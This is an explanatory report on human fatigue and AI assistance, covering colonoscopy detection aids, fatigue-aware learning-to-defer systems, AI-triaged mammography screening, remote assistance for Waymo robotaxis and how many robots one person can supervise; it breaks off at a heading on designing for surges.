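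Colonoscopy is one place to test constant help in real medical work. A doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some of these, including adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the video and mark possible polyps throughout the examination. If doctors find fewer polyps as they tire, the software might offset the decline without having to detect their tiredness.

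It isn't clear that doctors find fewer polyps later in the day. *Colonoscopic polyp detection rate is stable throughout the workday* found no decline, even in evening sessions, but describes conflicting results from other studies. *Proximal Sessile Serrated Adenomas Are More Prevalent in Caucasians* cites two studies in which detection was better in the morning, and another of more than 100,000 examinations in which afternoon procedures were 1.14 times as likely to find advanced growths. The results may differ partly because some doctors have worked all day by the afternoon while others have just started, as *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis* suggests.

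Two larger studies of AI assistance reached opposite results. *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* compared examinations early and late in each half-day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a conference abstract on 1,700 examinations in Montreal, compared each doctor's first three of the day with the fourth to seventh. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma:

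| | Without AI, early | Without AI, late | With AI, early | With AI, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* | 13.7% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 22.1% |
| Montreal | 39.4% | 40.9% | 49.9% | 39.9% |

In the half-day study, adenoma detection without AI fell by more than half between the early and later examinations, but with AI it hardly changed. This difference is probably too large to be chance. But even at the start, doctors without AI found adenomas in far fewer examinations than doctors in Montreal did, so the result may not apply to hospitals where detection is already good. In Montreal, detection without AI did not decline in the later examinations. The software was associated with about ten percentage points more detection in the early examinations and no benefit in the later ones.

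The Montreal researchers attribute this to alert fatigue. That is plausible because the software marks harmless bubbles and folds as well as polyps, but they measured what doctors found, not how they responded to the marks. Doctors might also have come to rely on the software and searched less carefully, or patients later in the day might have been different. *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method*, a smaller study of two doctors, doesn't settle the question because detection rose with AI in both the morning and the afternoon, but not significantly.

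Recording which marks doctors looked at, and whether each one was a polyp, would help distinguish these explanations. If doctors were ignoring correct marks late in the day, reducing the false ones might restore the benefit. If they had stopped searching for themselves, more accurate marks could make that worse, and a break or a shorter list of patients might help more.

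## Should an AI system send fewer cases to a tired expert?

An AI system can decide some cases alone and pass the rest to an expert, unlike colonoscopy software, which marks possible polyps but leaves every decision to the doctor. Researchers call training a system to make that choice "learning to defer". If the expert's accuracy falls during a session, it seems sensible for the system to gradually keep more cases. Two research groups proposed ways of doing this in 2026, and both report better results than with systems that ignore fatigue, but they tested their methods on simulated experts.

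### The basic rule

Let *a* be the probability that the AI's best answer to a case is right, and *h* the probability that the expert would be right. If all mistakes do equal harm, the rule that produces the fewest is:

pass the case to the expert if *h* ≥ *a*

Suppose a radiologist is right about 85% of chest X-rays. The AI should keep an X-ray on which it has a 95% chance of being right and send the radiologist one on which its chance is 60%. This rule depends on good estimates of both the AI's and the radiologist's chances of being right. An AI that estimates its chance at 90% when it is really 70% will keep cases that the radiologist should have had. The share of cases that the AI decides alone is called its coverage.

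Most learning-to-defer systems treat the expert's accuracy, *h*, as constant through the day. If it changes with time *t*, the rule for sending a case to the expert becomes *h*(*t*) ≥ *a*, and the same X-ray might go to the expert at nine in the morning but stay with the AI at five in the afternoon. Mou and colleagues point out that tracking the expert's accuracy helps only if it crosses the AI's. A radiologist whose accuracy falls from 98% to 90% should still get every case on which the AI has an 80% chance of being right.

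### A fatigue curve

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system called FALCON that predicts the expert's accuracy from the number of cases the expert has handled, *n*. The curve has two parts. Accuracy first rises from a starting level *w*₀ to a peak *w*ₚ as the expert warms up, which takes *n*₁ cases:

*h*(*n*) = *w*₀ + (*w*ₚ − *w*₀)(*n*/*n*₁)²

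After that, it falls towards a minimum *w*ₘ along an S-shaped curve:

*h*(*n*) = *w*ₘ + (*w*ₚ − *w*ₘ) / (1 + exp[*k*(*n* − *n*₂)])

Here *n*₂ is the point at which the decline is about halfway complete and *k* is its steepness. In the first example that Zhang and colleagues give, the expert starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and can fall to 70%, with *k* = 0.1. For a session of 100 cases, *n*₁ is 5 and *n*₂ is 37.5:

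| Cases the expert has handled | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 5 | 100% |
| 20 | 96% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 45 | 80% |
| 60 | 73% |
| 100 | 70% |

If the AI has an 80% chance of being right on a case, the case should therefore go to the expert until the expert has handled about 45 cases, and stay with the AI after that. If the AI's chance is 90%, the switch should come at about 31 cases. If it is 60%, the expert should always get the case, because even a very tired expert is right 70% of the time.

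### Saving the expert for hard cases

Each case the expert takes lowers their accuracy on all later cases. Comparing the two probabilities one case at a time leaves out this effect.

Suppose the 100 cases alternate between easy ones, on which the AI is right 90% of the time, and hard ones, on which it is right 60% of the time. The simple rule sends the expert everything for the first 30 cases, because a fresh expert is slightly better than the AI even on easy cases. By the time the expert gets only hard cases, half of the warm, accurate period has gone on cases the AI could have handled nearly as well. The results below follow from the example curve:

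| Who decides | Cases for the expert | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 75 |
| Expert alone | 100 | 81 |
| Whoever is more likely to be right on each case | 65 | 88 |
| Expert gets only the hard cases | 50 | 90 |

Saving the expert for hard cases produces about two more correct answers, and the expert handles 15 fewer cases. In this example, a hospital could get the benefit with a fixed rule and no fatigue model. Real cases don't divide so neatly into two kinds, so FALCON learns from experience which ones are worth the expert's effort.

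The software learns to choose between the AI and the expert through reinforcement learning, practising on simulated sessions. Each session uses a new set of images and a new expert curve, both drawn at random. The software bases each choice on the image and the number of cases the expert has already handled, and scores a point for each correct answer. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, makes choices that led to higher totals more likely, but limits how far the software's behaviour can change in one step.

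Designers can also set an upper and a lower limit on the expert's share of the work. To get a coverage of about 40%, for example, Zhang and colleagues set the limits at 55% and 65% of cases. Training then maximises

correct answers − *λ*₁ × (human work above the upper limit) − *λ*₂ × (shortfall below the lower limit)

The penalties *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ grow while the system breaks the corresponding limit. The upper limit protects the expert's time. The lower limit lets researchers compare methods at the same coverage, but it is harder to justify on a ward because it can force the system to send the expert a case that the AI would probably have got right.

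### How well FALCON did

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on photographs of everyday objects (Cifar100), photographs labelled by emotion (Flickr10K), colon tissue (Chaoyang) and microscope images of collagen fibres (MiceBone). They compared it with four methods that assume a constant expert. One-stage and two-stage methods learn to classify and to defer either together or separately, while L2D-Pop and EA-L2D adjust to an unfamiliar expert using a few of that expert's answers. The table shows accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage, in per cent:

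| | Cifar100 | Flickr10K | Chaoyang | MiceBone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage | 70.9 | 63.1 | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| Two-stage | 70.5 | 61.8 | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| L2D-Pop | 71.0 | 62.7 | 82.7 | 84.0 |
| EA-L2D | 66.3 | 63.3 | 82.4 | 84.6 |
| FALCON | 74.0 | 64.4 | 84.1 | 86.1 |

FALCON was best on all four, by 0.9 to 3 percentage points over the next best method. On Cifar100, Zhang and colleagues also varied how quickly the expert tired. When every method had trained on the exact fatigue pattern used in the test, FALCON's lead was 0.8 points with an expert who stayed accurate, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. We would expect this order if the benefit comes from allowing for fatigue.

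Looking ahead also seems to matter. The researchers trained another version with the case count and a memory of the session, but without reinforcement learning. It beat the standard one-stage method when the AI decided most of the cases and did worse when the expert decided most of them. FALCON beat both methods regardless of the share of cases the AI decided.

The simulated experts tire very quickly, though. On colon tissue, their accuracy peaks at 90% to 100%, then falls toward 60% to 70%, with half of the drop complete after 25 to 50 cases. Over long batches of real mammograms, English specialists did not get worse at finding cancer, and Norwegian radiologists' sensitivity fell by less than three percentage points. With a decline that small, the system would reassign few cases.

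Zhang and colleagues also tested FALCON using a decline measured in real radiologists, whose detection of cancers in a 1997 mammogram study fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. They applied that decline to a simulated expert classifying colon tissue, and FALCON again did best. This shows that the method can cope with a realistic pattern of decline, but no radiologist or pathologist worked with the system.

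### Learning from the expert's recent answers

FALCON counts cases, so it treats a well-rested radiologist the same as one who was up all night. Mou and colleagues instead try to infer changes in an expert's performance from their recent answers. Their method, EDA-L2D, gives a neural network each new case and whether the expert's most recent checked answer was right. The network retains information from earlier cases, so it can respond to a run of mistakes without assuming a particular fatigue curve.

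They also tested a simpler version that ignores the expert's answers and learns a separate deferral rule for each position in the session, such as the tenth case or the fortieth. The only comparison method was standard learning to defer, which ignores time.

For everyday photographs, the simulated experts followed the accuracy of three real people who had each labelled 200 images. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply, another had a temporary lapse, and the third changed more gently. For chest X-rays, the experts followed the working week of trainee radiologists. For abusive tweets, they followed three invented curves. The X-ray figures measure how well the system separates patients with a finding from those without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The others are accuracy:

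| | Ignores time | Rule for each position | Recent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, sharp decline | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Photographs, temporary lapse | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Photographs, gentle change | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| X-rays, general department | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| X-rays, emergency department | 0.774 | 0.807 | 0.806 |
| Tweets, steady decline | 90.7% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
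| Tweets, warm-up then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Tweets, improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.4% | 93.9% |

Both versions beat the standard method every time. But the version that uses the expert's answers did little better than the one that uses only the position in the session, and on photographs and X-rays it did no better overall. When Mou and colleagues stopped giving the network information about whether the expert had been right, its accuracy on photographs fell by at most 0.36 points. Most of the benefit came from a schedule the network had learned in training. A hospital whose experts tire predictably might therefore get most of the benefit from a schedule, without tracking anyone's mistakes.

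The record is more useful when the expert has an unexpectedly bad spell. When the expert's accuracy fell by 15 percentage points for five images, the record added 0.2 to 0.6 points of accuracy. The learned timetable can also make the network less accurate when experts stay late, which is when such a system is needed. When sessions ran ten images longer than in training and the third person's accuracy dropped by ten points, the network did 1.6 points worse than the standard method.

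Large declines were also rare among the people who labelled the photographs. Only 18 of the 2,571 became more than ten points less accurate between the first and second halves of their session. Mou and colleagues chose their three people from those 18. When they replayed the three people's real answers, the gains were similar to those in the simulation, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

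The X-ray results need the most caution. The pattern comes from 117,402 reports by trainees, but it measures how closely a trainee's draft matched the final report, which isn't the same as diagnostic accuracy. Mou and colleagues converted it to a realistic range of accuracy and found the changes were too small to affect which cases the system should pass on. This is a hint that fatigue-aware deferral might make little difference in an ordinary radiology department. They then multiplied the swings within each day by six for the general department and by three for the emergency department, so that accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%. They describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of how radiologists perform.

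### When the system stops asking

EDA-L2D learns how the expert is doing only from the cases it passes on. If a radiologist makes several mistakes before lunch, the system may stop sending cases. After lunch the radiologist may be fine again, but the system has no new answers to learn this from. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally passing on a case to check whether the expert has recovered. If the AI has an 80% chance of being right and a tired expert 73%, sending the expert five such cases in every hundred adds only about a third of an error.

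Five answers are very little evidence, however, and even ten cases leave room for error. Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time when fresh and 75% when tired. If the system flags tiredness whenever the expert makes two or more mistakes in ten cases, it will detect 76% of tired spells and wrongly flag a fresh expert 9% of the time. A tired expert may also have recovered by the tenth case.

The system also needs feedback on whether the expert was right. In the photograph experiment, Mou and colleagues delayed this feedback by up to ten images, and performance fell only slightly. In breast screening, it can take two years to discover that a radiologist missed a cancer, while further tests reveal a false alarm much sooner. A system that learned only from the results available so far would count a radiologist's false alarms but not the missed cancers. Mixing in cases with known answers would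 help fill that gap.

### Errors that aren't random

In both simulations, the expert's chance of being right doesn't depend on the case. Real experts find some cases harder than others, and these are often hard for the AI too. If the AI has low confidence in its reading of a scan because the image is blurred, a radiologist may be no better at reading it. Passing on mainly hard cases would also lower the expert's recorded accuracy, which the system could wrongly attribute to fatigue.

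Hard cases are probably more tiring as well. FALCON adds one to its count for every case, whether it takes two seconds or ten minutes. The count leaves out phone calls, teaching and poor sleep, and it doesn't go down during a session, even if the expert takes a break. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some cases are more demanding than others and plan to account for this.

Counting all errors equally may be an even bigger problem. The Norwegian radiologists missed more cancers as a batch went on but raised fewer false alarms. If 6 in every 1,000 women have cancer, the radiologists' overall accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.8%, because nearly all the women are healthy. A system that assigned cases by overall accuracy would therefore send the radiologists more cases as they missed more cancers. It would be safer to estimate missed disease and false alarms separately, weight each by the harm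 it does, and give the case to whoever has the lower expected harm.

### Cutting the work without measuring fatigue

Breast screening programmes have already used AI to reduce radiologists' reading, without trying to estimate how tired anyone is. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and it marked suspicious areas for them. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that came to light before the next round, or within two years of the last one:

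| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Reading work fell by 44% with AI support, and sensitivity was significantly higher. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be chance, though Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The trial's estimate ranges from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which was enough to meet its main aim of showing that AI support was not much worse on this measure.

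MASAI did not measure fatigue, so it can't show whether the radiologists were less tired. It also can't separate the effect of fewer readings from the effect of the marks on the images. But its fixed rule allocates human effort much like the "hard cases only" row in the earlier example. The AI takes over second readings of mammograms that are very probably normal, whatever the time of day, and at least one radiologist still looks at every woman's images.

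In a Spanish study of 31,301 women, radiologists did not read the mammograms that AI classified as low-risk, about two-thirds of the total, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The abstract, published by France's Institut national du cancer (2026), reports that radiologists' workload fell by 64% and cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But the share of women called back for more tests also rose, by 15%, and the study could not rule out an unacceptable increase. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian analysis of past scans in which a similar approach would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

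Reading fewer cases doesn't necessarily make radiologists less tired. Each reading takes only 30 to 60 seconds, and radiologists at Norwegian breast centres have many other duties. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that halving their screen reading would have only a low to moderate effect on their total workload. A hospital might also fill the time saved with other work.

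### What a trial would have to measure

Neither FALCON nor EDA-L2D has had a trial with working clinicians. A fair trial would compare fatigue-aware deferral with a good fixed rule like MASAI's, not just with a system that sends the same difficult cases at any hour. It would also include a group where the system followed a simple timetable, since the timetable accounted for most of the improvement in the photograph experiment.

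*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Roy, Sossavi and Molière) recommends reporting sensitivity, recall and the net number of human readings side by side. Net readings matter because replacing one of two radiologists with AI can create more disagreements for someone else to settle. A trial of fatigue-aware deferral would have to report these measures separately for cases the AI kept because its confidence was high and cases it kept because the expert seemed tired. Every kept case would need follow-up or an independent reading to show what the expert might have caught. The researchers would also have to shuffle the order of cases, so that the effect of harder cases late in a session isn't mistaken for fatigue, and record breaks, hours of sleep and the expert's other work.

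If fatigue-aware deferral raised sensitivity from 80% to 83%, such a trial would need about 2,600 cancers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 8 in every 1,000 women in MASAI's AI group had cancer, so each group would need more than 300,000 women, roughly six times as many as in MASAI.

Researchers could start with a cheaper study, using records from programmes where two radiologists read every mammogram. They could calculate which cases the system would have withheld from a tired reader and check what that reader decided. If the system would rarely have changed the outcome, there would be little reason to run a trial.

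### Other people, breaks and delay

FALCON chooses only between the AI and the expert on duty, so a hospital should consider a third option when neither is good. For example, if the AI has a 75% chance of being right and the tired expert has a 73% chance, the AI should keep the case, but there is still a 25% chance of error.

A rested colleague might have a 92% chance of being right. Waiting for that colleague would prevent 17 errors in every 100 such cases, so it is worthwhile if

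0.17 × (harm from an error) > (harm from the delay)

A screening mammogram can usually wait until morning, but a scan for a suspected stroke can't. When the AI has a 98% chance of being right, waiting for the colleague would only make things worse. The AI should therefore hold a case for the colleague only when it is unsure and the delay is safe.

Mou and colleagues suggest keeping a separate record for each of several experts and sending each case to whoever is currently most reliable. That person would then get the most work and tire soonest, so the system would have to look ahead, as FALCON does. Sending cases to someone else may not help at four in the morning, when the only colleague available may be just as tired.

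A break could help more than any change to the software. If a rest brought the expert in the example back from the 60th case on the curve to the 30th, their accuracy would rise from 73% to 90%, which is higher than the AI's on most difficult cases. Nobody has shown that a break works this well. FALCON doesn't include breaks as an option, because the expert in its simulation recovers only between sessions.

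The AI could also hide a staffing problem. If it quietly takes over whenever radiologists are exhausted, fewer people will notice how often they are exhausted. The hospital should count the cases the AI kept because of fatigue and treat a rising number as a reason to change the rota.

### Who answers for a case the AI kept?

Suppose the AI reads a scan itself at the end of a long shift, instead of sending it to the radiologist, because the radiologist seems tired, and it misses a tumour. It would be unfair to hold the radiologist responsible for the diagnosis, even if they were listed as the system's supervisor, because they never saw the scan. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the radiologist had neither the knowledge nor the power to prevent the mistake.

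The hospital is much more responsible, because it chose the rule, set the limits on human work and wrote the rota. The manufacturer should be held responsible if the AI was less accurate than promised. The hospital could reply that the tired radiologist would have been even more likely to miss the tumour. That is a reasonable defence of using the AI instead, but not of limiting the patient to those two options when a colleague could have read the scan the next morning.

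A case the AI keeps because the expert is tired is also different from one it keeps because it is confident. The Norwegian study of reading time notes that European rules on human oversight might one day allow AI alone to read low-risk mammograms. A scan the AI keeps because the expert is tired may carry a much higher risk, and the patient could reasonably expect a person to look at it.

Mou and colleagues say experts should be able to override the system. To do that, a radiologist must be able to see which cases the AI kept and why. Radiologists may misjudge their own tiredness, so taking a case back late in a shift could make an error more likely. It would be safer to let them send the case to a colleague or hold it for the morning. The hospital should record the AI's estimated chance of being right, the reason it kept the case and who else was available, so that an investigator can later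 tell whether there was a better choice. This doesn't require a permanent score of each radiologist's fatigue, and Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use records of experts' mistakes to monitor them.

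## How many robots can one person supervise?

A robot supervisor may be responsible for twenty machines moving at once. How many one person can handle depends on how often the robots need help, how long the help takes and what happens to a robot that has to wait. Fatigue and distraction can make both the help and the wait longer.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, describe a way of estimating it that Olsen and Goodrich proposed in 2003. Neglect time, *NT*, is how long a robot can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long the operator needs to deal with it. Then

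fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT*

If a robot can work alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, it takes up one minute in every ten, so one operator can look after ten robots in turn. If a tired operator needs a minute and a half for each robot, the number they can look after, called the fan-out, falls to seven.

The formula assumes that each robot needs help just as the operator becomes free. In practice a robot may wait while the operator helps another one, works out what has happened or fails to notice the request. The engineer Mary Cummings and colleagues therefore added waiting time, *WT*:

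fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

With no waiting, this gives the same answer as before. With an average wait of two minutes, fan-out falls from ten to four.

The difficulty is that the wait itself depends on the number of robots. This table comes from a standard queueing model in which robots stop at random moments, after 9 minutes on average, and need help for 1 minute on average:

| Robots | Average wait | Time the operator is busy | Robots working at any moment |
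|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21 seconds | 39% | 3.5 |
| 6 | 43 seconds | 56% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 2 minutes | 83% | 7.5 |
| 20 | 10 minutes | nearly 100% | 9.0 |

With ten robots, the wait for the operator's attention is two minutes, which cuts Cummings's estimate of how many robots one person can supervise to four. But with four robots the wait would be only 21 seconds, which raises the estimate again. The number of robots assumed and the number estimated match at about six.

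An operator supervising six robots is still free almost half the time, so six isn't a hard limit. A company whose robots can wait safely might prefer ten and accept that a quarter of them will be standing still. Going from ten to twenty would make little sense, since the extra ten robots would add only one and a half robots' worth of work.

### When many robots need help at once

Several robots can need help at once purely by chance. Suppose one person supervises twenty delivery robots, and each asks a question every 40 minutes on average, independently of the others. The supervisor then gets a question every two minutes on average, but about five separate minutes in a six-hour shift will bring three or more. A supervisor who easily handles the average rate may not keep up during those minutes.

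Problems with a shared cause are much worse because they make many robots need help more often at the same time. A storm can bring down trees on many routes, and a power cut can turn off every traffic light in a district.

A hypothetical fleet of 829 robotaxis shows how quickly a rise in requests can overwhelm the people answering them. If 70 remote assistants take 30 seconds per request, they can answer 140 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, when each car asks for help every 20 minutes, the fleet sends about 41 requests a minute and the assistants are idle most of the time. If a blackout makes each car ask every five minutes, the fleet sends 166 a minute and the backlog grows by 26 a minute. Fan-out, the number of cars each assistant can handle, falls from 41 to 11.

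The backlog doesn't grow at that rate for long, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't send new requests. Once all the assistants are constantly busy, the average wait settles at about

*N* × *s* / *A* − *T* − *s*

where *N* is the number of cars, *A* the number of assistants, *s* the time per answer and *T* the driving time between requests. For this fleet, the wait is only about 25 seconds. But if the assistants take 40 seconds per answer instead of 30, it rises to more than two minutes. On the ordinary day, the same slowdown would hardly matter, because there would still be plenty of free assistants. Slow answers from tired or distracted staff therefore do most harm during a surge.

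### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) described how its robotaxis responded in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer.

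The first lights failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo started recalling some of them to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal and answers took longer. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park the cars or recall them. Waymo doesn't explain why the surge came five hours into the blackout, though nightfall and evening traffic may have contributed.

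Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, or about two per vehicle. That figure includes stops from all causes, including ordinary traffic, so it overstates how often cars were waiting for an answer at a dark light. It also counts a two-minute stop and an hour-long stop equally. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and staff or first responders had to retrieve it after the others.

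Waymo said in an earlier account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out that day. It also said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it first deployed the cars and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. Staff who can easily handle such requests from a few cars can be overloaded when hundreds of cars send them.

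The city reported more serious problems. At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a March 2026 hearing. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for first responders, and in one case the company took almost an hour to respond to the city.

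SFCTA writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 were in the area, so it seems to have counted each stop as a separate vehicle. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with the filing, because 63 is just under 4% of 1,593.

At the hearing, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote operators to vehicles. The figure of about 70 assistants for 3,000 vehicles comes from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published two weeks before the hearing. The 70 include a team that handles collisions and works with emergency services, so fewer may have been available for routine questions. The figure is also from February, so it doesn't show how many assistants were working on the night of the blackout.

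A ratio of 43 vehicles per assistant could work on average if each answer took 30 seconds and each vehicle asked for help no more than about once every 21 minutes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the senator questioned refused to say how often their assistants step in. Without that figure and the usual time per answer, outsiders can learn little from a staffing ratio about how busy the staff are.

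### A wrong answer about a school bus

A remote assistant who answers promptly can still be wrong. Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported these details in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

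Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers made the same mistake or ignored the law. But the Waymo car had stopped correctly before requesting help, and the remote assistant's answer made it less safe. Markey's office asked whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw out-of-date images because of a slow connection. The licence concern applies mainly to Waymo's overseas assistants, who make up half of its remote workforce, but this one was in Michigan. Waymo's connections within the United States typically take about 0.15 seconds each way, so a normal delay is unlikely to explain a wrong answer about a stationary bus.

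Waymo attributed the slow answers during the San Francisco blackout to the number of requests. NTSB's report on the bus is preliminary and doesn't explain the wrong answer. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Fatigue or distraction could have played a part in either case, although there is no published finding that an assistant was tired or distracted. To find out, investigators would need to know how long the assistant had been working, how many requests had come in that hour, how long the assistant looked at the images and what else was on the screen.

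Designers can make such mistakes less dangerous before they know the cause. One assistant's answer could be enough to keep a car stopped, but a second assistant could have to agree before the car drives past a possible school bus. Requiring a second answer would double the work for those requests, so it makes sense only where a wrong answer could hurt someone. The second assistant should answer without seeing the first one's answer.

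### One person and a hundred robots

In some military experiments, one person supervises far more robots than the fan-out formula would suggest, because the operator commands groups instead of individual robots. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can, based on a field exercise in November 2021 at a US Army training site built to resemble a town. A commander in a virtual-reality headset directed drones and ground robots as they searched buildings for markers that stood for bombs, enemies and useful information.

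On the main days of the exercise, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones, which the commander directed in the same way as the real ones. The largest swarm had 140 real vehicles, but the team's two commanders ran it together.

Software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and noise. It classified 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. Adams says in Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that overload typically lasted three to five minutes and came at stressful times, such as a day when strong winds caused trouble for the drones.

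The 3.2% figure is less certain than it looks. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task. A constant value can't show when the commander had too much to look at, which is probably the main danger in virtual reality. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers replaced its missing readings with random values from the range it had recorded.

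Both commanders had helped develop the system and had used it for years, so a newly trained operator would probably find the job harder. They also had help from people who changed batteries, watched for safety problems in the field and ran the computer that passed on commands, and from the experimenter, who relayed radio messages. The mission could continue after the scenario had disabled many vehicles, whereas a robotaxi company can't leave a few cars stuck at junctions.

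Still, the experiment shows how one person can direct so many machines. The commander could start a prepared plan with one action, or choose a "play", such as surveying a building, and let the software pick suitable vehicles. Adams says workload rose while the commander adjusted a play and fell once the play had started, but hardly changed when the commander started a prepared plan. Drones with low batteries arranged their own replacements, and the display left out information the commander didn't need. If a hundred robots work in five groups, and the robots in each group can coordinate by themselves, the commander has about five things to follow. If they can't, the commander's work may grow faster than the number of robots. Taranta and colleagues give the example of an operator who must switch back and forth between two robots pushing the same box.

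The commanders were also tired, which is rare in such studies. The team spent an average of 13.5 hours a day at the site, seven days a week. On two morning shifts, the commanders rated their own fatigue at an average of about 52 out of 100. They carried on with their missions, but two people are too few to measure how much tiredness reduces the number of robots someone can command.

Taranta and colleagues, whose team took part in the same programme, report that one user controlled 174 real vehicles at the November 2021 event. This shows that their system can pass one person's commands to a large swarm, but not how well that person could have handled many separate problems at once.

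*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that asks for the operator's attention only when it needs a decision or a check. In a test with one operator and 40 simulated robots fighting fires and rescuing people at a chemical plant, the paper reports 77% fewer interventions and 49% less physiological stress. But the operator still made 140 inputs in an 11-minute mission, or about one every five seconds. Few people could keep that up for a whole shift, and the test was too short to show when they would start to tire.

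### When the number of robots changes

The number of robots an operator supervises can change during a shift, as machines break down, finish their work or are reassigned to a colleague. In the drone-clip experiment by Hunt and colleagues, workload ratings tended to stay high after the number of drones fell slightly.

This lingering effect was clearest when two drones left, weaker when four left and absent when eight or more did. Adding a few drones had the opposite effect, with ratings equal to or lower than those for a swarm that had stayed the same size. Hunt and colleagues think a large change may cause a mental reset.

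If the same is true at work, a company that wants to relieve an overloaded supervisor should take away several robots at once, even if it returns them gradually. But the viewers rated their workload after each seven-second clip, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts for seconds or for half an hour. The ratings also measured how busy the viewers felt, and small changes in the number of drones had little effect on how accurately they answered.

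### Delivery robots in Seoul

The best recent figures from everyday work come from Woowa Brothers, a company with an interest in good results, which runs a robot delivery service in Seoul's Gangnam district. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports that the service started in February 2025 with four robots and now has more than 20, which operate 14 hours a day. Remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of the original level. One operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start.

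These figures are consistent with the fan-out formula. If a robot needs help an eighth as often and each intervention takes as long as before, one person can supervise eight times as many robots, or 16 to 24. The company also stopped requiring operators to watch every robot continuously, and now gives them a task only when a robot needs help. That probably made a large difference, because someone who has to watch every screen can't handle many robots even if the robots rarely need help.

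The headline figure of 99.2% is less informative because it is a share of the distance travelled. A robot that waits ten minutes for an answer covers no distance, so the wait doesn't lower the figure. The number of requests per hour, the time taken to answer them and the longest wait would be better measures of the operator's job. The area has just over 20 robots, so "more than 20" means one person can oversee roughly the whole local fleet on a normal day, but it doesn't show how that person copes when snow stops half the robots.

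An operator who handles only requests relies on each robot to detect when it needs help. If a robot confidently misreads a situation, it won't send a request, and there may be nobody watching. A company that moves from continuous watching to requests should therefore check a sample of journeys in which the robot never requested help.

### Designing for surges

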